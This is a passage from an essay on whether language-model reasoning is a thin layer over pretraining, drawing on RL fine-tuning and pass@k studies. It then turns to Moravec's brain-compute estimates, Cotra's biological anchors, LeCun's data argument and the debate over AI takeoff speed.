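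If this is the reason, recordings of what people do should help where their descriptions don't. Figure tested this by training two models on the same chores in the same way, after one had first learned from a large collection of human behaviour. That model succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 9%. The better model had started from random numbers, whereas Figure's previous one had started from a model already trained on images and language. Its skill at making beds therefore came from the bottom of Moravec's pool, although it learned from people who already knew how to make a bed.

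## Whether reasoning in language models is a thin layer over training

Researchers can come close to comparing a language model with itself before it could reason, which nobody can do with a human brain. Developers usually train a reasoning model in two broad stages. With copies from before and after the second stage, researchers can give both the same problems, count the examples used in between, and measure how much the training changed the model. If the second stage is small, the model's step-by-step reasoning is a thin layer in a fairly literal sense.

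In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a passage from the text before it. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more likely. This continues over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and the result is called a base model.

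Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the second stage, which often starts with the model imitating worked solutions. Reinforcement learning follows, and for mathematics a program can check the answers. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. A common method scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its result is from the group's average, so the two right answers get about +1.7 each and the six wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes whatever distinguished the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

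### A thousand worked examples

In early 2025, two teams tried to find out how few worked solutions a model needs to learn to reason at length. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that could follow instructions but did not reason at length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,000 questions with step-by-step solutions written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers kept the model working by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to finish. Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model probably learned more about how to approach a problem than about mathematics.

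Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, raised the score on the same competition from 16.5% to 57.1% by training on 817 examples. The teams tested the model before this training in different ways, so their gains are not directly comparable. Ye and colleagues then trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples. It had the same size and design but had seen less and poorer mathematics and code in pretraining, and it scored only 10.0%. They conclude that the model must already have the knowledge, and that the examples show it how to use what it knows.

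However, the second stage was larger than the number of examples suggests. Ye and colleagues selected their 817 problems from tens of millions, with help from strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote some of the solutions. By Muennighoff and colleagues' count, DeepSeek-R1 had needed far more than 800,000 examples. The new model inherited part of its skill, so we can't tell from its short training how hard that skill was to acquire the first time.

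### Thirteen numbers

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, at least when nobody gives the model solutions to copy. It also seems to change surprisingly few of the model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged, even after more than 8,000 training steps. Training models to imitate worked solutions left only 6% to 15% of the parameters unchanged.

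But an unchanged parameter is weak evidence that training did little, because this measure depends on rounding. These models store each parameter in 16 bits, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format cannot record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the parameter's value. A parameter of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.5 unless training moves it by about 0.002, and reinforcement learning takes very small steps. With 32 bits, few parameters stay unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding is only part of the explanation, because reinforcement learning also keeps making its visible changes in the same regions of a model. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of changed parameters grows as training continues.

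In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach by limiting how much training could change the model. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained just 13 new numbers, each controlling a fixed pattern of adjustments to the model's existing parameters. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

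The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is too small to store the answers to the 7,500 training problems. They were fairly easy to find, since the model made only about 90,000 attempts in training. The gain on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a score from a different team's evaluation. The results on a broader set of six benchmarks are more convincing. There, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

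*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) later used the same method with even fewer numbers, describing updates as small as a single number. Morris and colleagues, however, had found that a one-number update improved GSM8K scores by only about four percentage points.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training a few numbers is enough because the model already contains the mathematical knowledge and training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. Their other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

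### What 256 attempts can show

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out ability the base model already has, the base model should sometimes solve the same problems as the trained model. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. These are the average scores:

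| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets only one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

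The base model may have reached some correct answers by lucky guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 GSM8K problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps. Guessing is also less of a concern for the programming results, since it is very hard to pass a set of software tests that way.

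More recent work has found the same thing on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 problems for which a model's single most likely answer was correct only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that account for the gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's one-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the base model matched the trained model at 256 attempts. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright",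 as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

The other 4% of choices were hard to imitate, which suggests that a few well-placed decisions can require good judgement even if they form a very thin layer. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. Most of the useful substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

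### Problems the base model could not solve

Training can also add abilities that don't show up in an average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but the total number of solvable problems did not rise because even more stopped being solvable. The base model may already have been able to solve a few of the newly solved problems occasionally, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

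Longer training may add more. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve some problems that their base models miss even with extensive sampling. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mostly taught a model to format its answers correctly, but another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when formatting was ignored in grading.

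The clearest evidence comes from an artificial puzzle. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution made of single steps was too long to fit within that limit.

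At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Similarly, a Qwen model taught to simplify logical circuits solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, and it correctly used one shortcut that its training had never required.

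The pretrained model could already do the steps, and its main problem was that the token limit left too little room to write them out. But people also improve in large part by combining familiar steps into a new one, as when a child no longer has to add on her fingers.

Models normally learn nothing from problems they always fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to change this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, had a teacher write structured solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. The average score at 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models' average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This is good evidence that training can extend a model's limits, but the new methods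 came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model could go beyond its base model's limits by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

I think the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 75% of the time. It will get the whole solution right about once in 315 attempts, and has a 56% chance of doing so at least once in 256. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed in 82% of single attempts, and judged by pass@k, it will seem to have had the ability before training. With 40 steps, the base model would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, and the trained model about two times in three. The ability would then look new, even though training improved each step by the same amount as before.

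In people, too, deliberate reasoning may help in large part by making each step reliable. We wouldn't usually say a student can solve a problem if they solve it once in 315 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right. The pass@k studies also used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the mathematical proofs of 2026.

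### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They identified patterns of activity inside the model, worked out which ones influenced which others, and tested this by suppressing some of them. They found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. An estimate between 88 and 97, for example, would leave 95 as the only candidate.

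When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The routes they traced for this sum look quite unlike that explanation, though their tracing method is incomplete and gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave plausible reasons that had little to do with what had influenced them. Claude seems to have a kind of unconscious competence at small sums and a separate ability to explain sums as people do. Unlike the shoppers, who were guessing about their own behaviour, Claude learned its explanation from people's descriptions of how they add, many of which were true. An adult who carries a 1 in her head can usually remember doing it. Claude's internal activity might also leave traces that it could consult later, but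 pretraining rewards it for writing what a person would write, even if that is false of Claude.

The mismatch also concerns a sum done in a single pass. If Claude writes out the carrying before it answers, each written digit becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can help produce the answer, as they do for a person with pencil and paper. Models are getting better at solving problems without written steps. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

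### A base made of other people's reasoning

Someone who holds the thin-layer view could cite these results as support. In the models that researchers have studied this way, a small, late addition greatly improves reasoning, but only because of the vast base beneath it. However, Moravec thought the base of human reasoning was mostly perception and movement, while a language model's base is mostly text. That text already contains reasoning, in proofs, textbooks, legal arguments and forum threads where people correct mistakes.

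Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, trace language models' apparent reasoning to texts in which people had already reasoned, and argue that the models only seem to reason. Kempt and Lavie disagree. They argue that a model that tries out steps, finds its own errors and builds on what it has written is doing much of what people do when they think aloud. They still expect its reasoning to be more brittle than ours, because the model lacks grounding and common sense. But even if they are right, the model learned much of its reasoning from people during training, the supposedly lower stage.

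Ye and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen models supports this reading. The model pretrained on more and better mathematics did far better after the same short training. A thin top layer was enough for that model because it had already learned more of the reasoning in pretraining.

A pretrained model is therefore more like an adult who has read an enormous amount but has never had to show their working than like an animal that can see and move. A short course could make a big difference to such a person, just as Luria's villagers needed only a little schooling before they would answer questions about bears they had never seen. The results fit the cultural view at least as well as Moravec's, since the models acquired both layers largely from what people had written. The results also show that a tiny change can transform what a system does, as Berwick and Chomsky's account of language requires,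 but they don't show that an ape's brain was a suitable base for such a change.

To test Moravec's claim, researchers would have to change what the base contains. They could pretrain a model on video and recordings of movement, without any language, and then measure how much reinforcement learning it needed to do mathematics. If it needed only a little, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

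Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a small version of such a test with their letter puzzle. They pretrained two models on data in which shortening steps were about equally common. In the first model's data these steps tended to come in unbroken runs, while in the second's they were more scattered among steps that made the string longer. Reinforcement learning produced far more of the valid shortcuts in the first model. The second had learned the same rules, but its data contained many fewer examples of one shortening step following another.

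## What follows for estimates of how hard general intelligence is

Abdulsalam and colleagues' two models had learned the same rules, but one was much closer to finding shortcuts. Forecasters face a larger version of this problem when they try to judge, from what machines do now, how much work remains before general intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person.

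Suppose engineers built a robot with the abilities of a monkey. It could climb, handle objects and recognise its companions, but could not follow a proof. On the thin-layer view, the engineers would have done most of the work of building general intelligence, and could add reasoning fairly quickly. Moravec expected this last stage to need no great intellectual leaps.

On the deep-reasoning view, the robot might stay at a monkey's level for decades. Faster chips would speed it up without giving it the machinery for roles and relations. A forecaster who extrapolated from its excellent progress at climbing would then be badly wrong.

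On the cultural view, getting from a robot with a monkey's abilities to general intelligence depends mainly on whether the robot can learn from people. If it can, it needs teachers and written knowledge more than a new kind of brain. Engineers might even skip many of the monkey's abilities and train a machine directly on written knowledge, which is roughly what they did with language models. Because nobody built a machine with a monkey's abilities first, the thin-layer view's prediction that reasoning would soon follow remains untested.

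### From a retina to a brain

Moravec thought computing power would largely determine when AI reached human-level intelligence. By his account, computers became far cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers also had less to spend on each one, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. To estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, he started with the retina, because engineers had written vision programs that did a similar job.

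In his 1998 paper, Moravec says that the retina reports on about a million points of an image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

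Scaling from the retina to the brain is the weakest step. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina has 100 million, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving a trillion instructions a second. He scaled by volume instead because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger, but a larger neuron doesn't necessarily do 100 times as much work.

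Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, so the estimate would be right if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called this plausible, but nobody had measured it, and someone with an estimate ten times as high could have found a three-hundredth plausible too.

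Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had already risen a hundredfold, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he put it at a trillion operations a second, which others in the field thought horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI only needed some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a trillion-operation machine in about ten years. That effort never happened, and by the 1990s he was predicting that a $1,000 computer would reach 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030.

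In 2000, Moravec wrote that humanlike computing power was "just thirty years away". He estimated that the brain had the computing power of about a million of the PCs then on sale. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, so his forecast implied that computing power would double every 18 months.

Chips reached the forecast speed early. By 2020, the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could do up to about 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a card for home computers, the RTX 4090, that came close to this speed for about $1,600. These chips are this fast only on certain kinds of arithmetic, but the forecast was still very good.

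Moravec thought a humanlike machine would also need 100 trillion bytes of memory, one for each connection between the brain's neurons, but the V100 had at most 32 billion bytes, about a three-thousandth of that.

His forecast of how the computing would be used was much less accurate. He expected a mass market for robots within the decade, and thought robotics would overtake information technology as the world's largest industry. He thought household robots might start with a small vacuum cleaner and eventually lead to human-scale "universal" robots, whose minds would run at 10 billion calculations a second, about the level of a lizard. A V100 is 10,000 times as fast, but putting one in a robot doesn't make the robot as agile as a lizard, because somebody still has to produce the software.

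### Enough bricks for a bridge

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, objected that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, including anticipating movement, adapting to different lighting and signaling when something expected fails to appear. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output suggest that it does 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers, since the networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

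Carlsmith relied more on counting signals. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections, and he thought each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain at any task, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

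This method doesn't depend on any view about layers, because it treats a connection that helps with balance the same as one that helps with algebra. The result therefore can't show how much of the total is for reasoning. Carlsmith compares his project to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough for a new one. The answer may be far more than the minimum, and it doesn't include a design for the new bridge. Someone who holds the deep-reasoning view could accept all his numbers and say that reasoning is difficult because the design is missing.

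Running a system also takes much less computing than training it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games of Go.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of training. In a 2020 draft report, she asked when a developer could afford to train an AI model with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She treated the brain as a trained system, but it is unclear when its training began. A child learns for a couple of decades, while evolution had been shaping nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. Her six answers, which she called biological anchors, appear in a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation:

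| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short tasks | A brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium tasks | A brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
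| Long tasks | A brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computing as animals have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

The lifetime figure includes a large adjustment. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ in 32 years. Cotra's median was 10,000 times higher, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She compared dialysis machines with kidneys, for instance. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most such comparisons have little to do with AI. They would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they were a poor measure of how good learning algorithms were in 2020.

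The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, and the choice between them depends on how much a newborn brain already contains. Anyone who takes Moravec's remark about a billion years of experience literally might choose the evolution anchor. The genome anchor is a compromise, since a genome is small even if finding it took a very long search.

The evolution anchor also gives almost no weight to the step from ape to human. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. A million apes with brains as powerful as ours would have done about 2 × 10³⁵ operations in 6 million years, or roughly a 500,000th of the anchor's total of 10⁴¹. That share is about right on the thin-layer view, but on the deep-reasoning view it reflects the number of tiny ancestors rather than the difficulty of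 the problem. If intelligence evolved here only through extraordinary luck, even 10⁴¹ could be too low.

Cotra's median date was about 2050, with an 8% chance before 2030. In 2022 she moved her median up to 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that forecasts she had made in January already felt much too conservative. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

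Her dates were too late mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms, which has nothing to do with brains. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was about 3. Computing also grew faster than she expected, so the effective computing power used for training grew 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6. Starting from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, it would take about 21 years to reach the medium-task anchor at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one.

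Developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train their newest models, so any figure for 2026 is rough. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022. If the computation used in the largest training runs has since grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, as in the recent trend, they now use about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's anchors assumed the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since then, such a run is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the lifetime anchor and much less than the others.

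It is hard to say which anchor this supports, because each anchor gives a single threshold for a machine that transforms the world, while today's models can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't get a shirt into a washing machine. Rapid growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less for the date. Growth of 10.7 times a year would cover the gap between the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor in less than 13 years, although developers may run short of chips, electricity or money first.

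Karnofsky argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* for a more modest use of such estimates. Many forecasters have since stopped basing their estimates on the brain and instead extrapolate from what models can do. For example, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI taking over a developer's coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon results. This approach doesn't require a theory of how the mind is layered, but a trend in software tasks is weak evidence about physical tasks such as laundry.

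### What a four-year-old has seen

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence. Gurevich and Blass (2024) quote his figures in *On logic and generative AI*. A language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex in that time, 50 times as much. He concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world.

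LeCun's figure is equivalent to about 17 million bytes a second, slightly more than Zheng and Meister's upper limit for an optic nerve. Most of this is repetition, because a wall looks much the same from one moment to the next. High-definition video contains about 1.5 billion bits a second before compression, and streaming services can send it at about 5 million, a 300th as much, with little visible loss. If a child's visual data could be compressed even 50-fold, LeCun's 50-fold difference would disappear. This comparison is a little unfair to LeCun, since the retina has already compressed the signal and text can be compressed too. But the amount of data a child receives clearly depends on what we count. The child would have taken in only about 72 megabytes at the ten bits a second that people seem to handle when they think and act.

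LeCun could reply that repetition is useful, and it does seem to help a child learn the shape of a cup by seeing it from a hundred angles. But children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, and they still learn to talk, reason and understand everyday life. So that much visual data evidently isn't essential, though experience of the world may be, since these children still have touch, hearing and other people to learn from.

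The performance of language models gives his argument mixed support. In 2024 he said they lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Gurevich and Blass tested their understanding of the physical world by asking Google's Gemini how many animals there would be if someone put two of one kind and three of another in a closed space. It answered five, and said there would still be five a month later, even though by then some might have eaten the others, died or had young. When they asked again early the next month, Gemini's answers were better but still had gaps.

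LeCun's doubts about reasoning have held up poorly, at least in mathematics, while his doubts about the physical world seem better supported after the tests with dishes and laundry. Newer models also learn from pictures and from programs that check their answers, so they are not a clean test of learning from text alone. Still, a count of bytes could not have predicted this uneven result, because a page of a proof contains far less data than a minute of looking at a wall but is much more useful to somebody learning mathematics.

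### From apes to people

Brooks took the short time between apes and people as a sign that reasoning was easy to add. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that AI could overtake people quickly. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same general design, but people have built rockets, while chimpanzees use tools such as sticks to fish for termites. A fairly small change in the brain therefore seems to have produced an enormous difference in ability. If AI reaches a similar point, a few more improvements might take it from modest ability to far beyond ours. It could then design better AI, which would speed up progress further.

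Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. He concluded that we should not be surprised if simple changes could make them much better at these things (quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*).

Suppose a company has spent years making bicycles that carry heavier loads, and then customers start racing them. Adding gears might make the bicycles much faster almost at once, because nobody had been trying to make them fast. If customers had wanted speed from the start, the company would have added gears long before, and the improvement would have been more gradual. Christiano thinks AI resembles the second case, since developers are always trying to make it more useful.

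This is a good reason not to infer the speed of AI progress directly from the fossil record. But developers may miss simple changes too. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* includes the reply that such changes almost certainly existed, since humans evolved, and that the question is whether people would fail to find the equivalent for AI. The experiment with 13 trained numbers shows that tiny changes can still matter in a system that developers have already worked hard to improve, though the effect was much smaller than the difference between apes and humans.

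The cultural view suggests another reply. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against expecting AI's abilities to leap ahead suddenly, as ours seemed to. In most species, he says, what an animal learns dies with it, but human culture lets each generation pass on some of what it has learned. If that caused the leap, AI may not make an equivalent one, because language models are already trained on much of what people have written.

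But as Moravec pointed out in 1998, one machine's training can be copied to any number of others, which are then "born" fully educated. People pass on only a fraction of what they know, and each child needs years to absorb it. So even if culture explains the human leap, AI might gain a further advantage of the same kind. It is also hard to separate the effects of culture from those of individual intelligence in the evolutionary record, because our ancestors seem to have developed both over much the same period.

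Progress since 2018 has mostly been as gradual as Christiano expected. Astral Codex Ten finds only one kink since 2020, around 2024, when the length of tasks that models could do began to grow faster after developers let them reason for longer before answering. Yet gradual improvement can have abrupt results. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 but succeeded in November with Alpöge's help. Someone who tracked only solved problems would have seen a sudden jump, even if Claude had been improving steadily.

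### Effort, dates and early successes

If a task feels hard, people may be so bad at it that a machine could easily outperform them. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction a second, so even a simple machine could beat us at arithmetic. But a forecaster who ranked unsolved problems by how much effort they take people would underestimate how hard laundry is to automate, because people find it easy.

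An ability's late arrival in evolution is some evidence that the last step was small *for an ape*, provided that the step became possible only recently. Engineers start from something else, perhaps a language model that has never handled an object or a robot that can walk but can't use language. The fossil record doesn't show how hard it would be to add the missing abilities to either.

Early automation is the best evidence of the three, because it shows that a machine can do the task without the abilities it still lacks. Deep Blue showed that world-class chess doesn't require vision, but its success didn't indicate when machines would be able to see. Image recognition took another 15 years, even though Deep Blue already had a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec attributed to the whole brain. The rate at which robots are improving at laundry and similar chores is a better guide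 to when they will be able to do the laundry.
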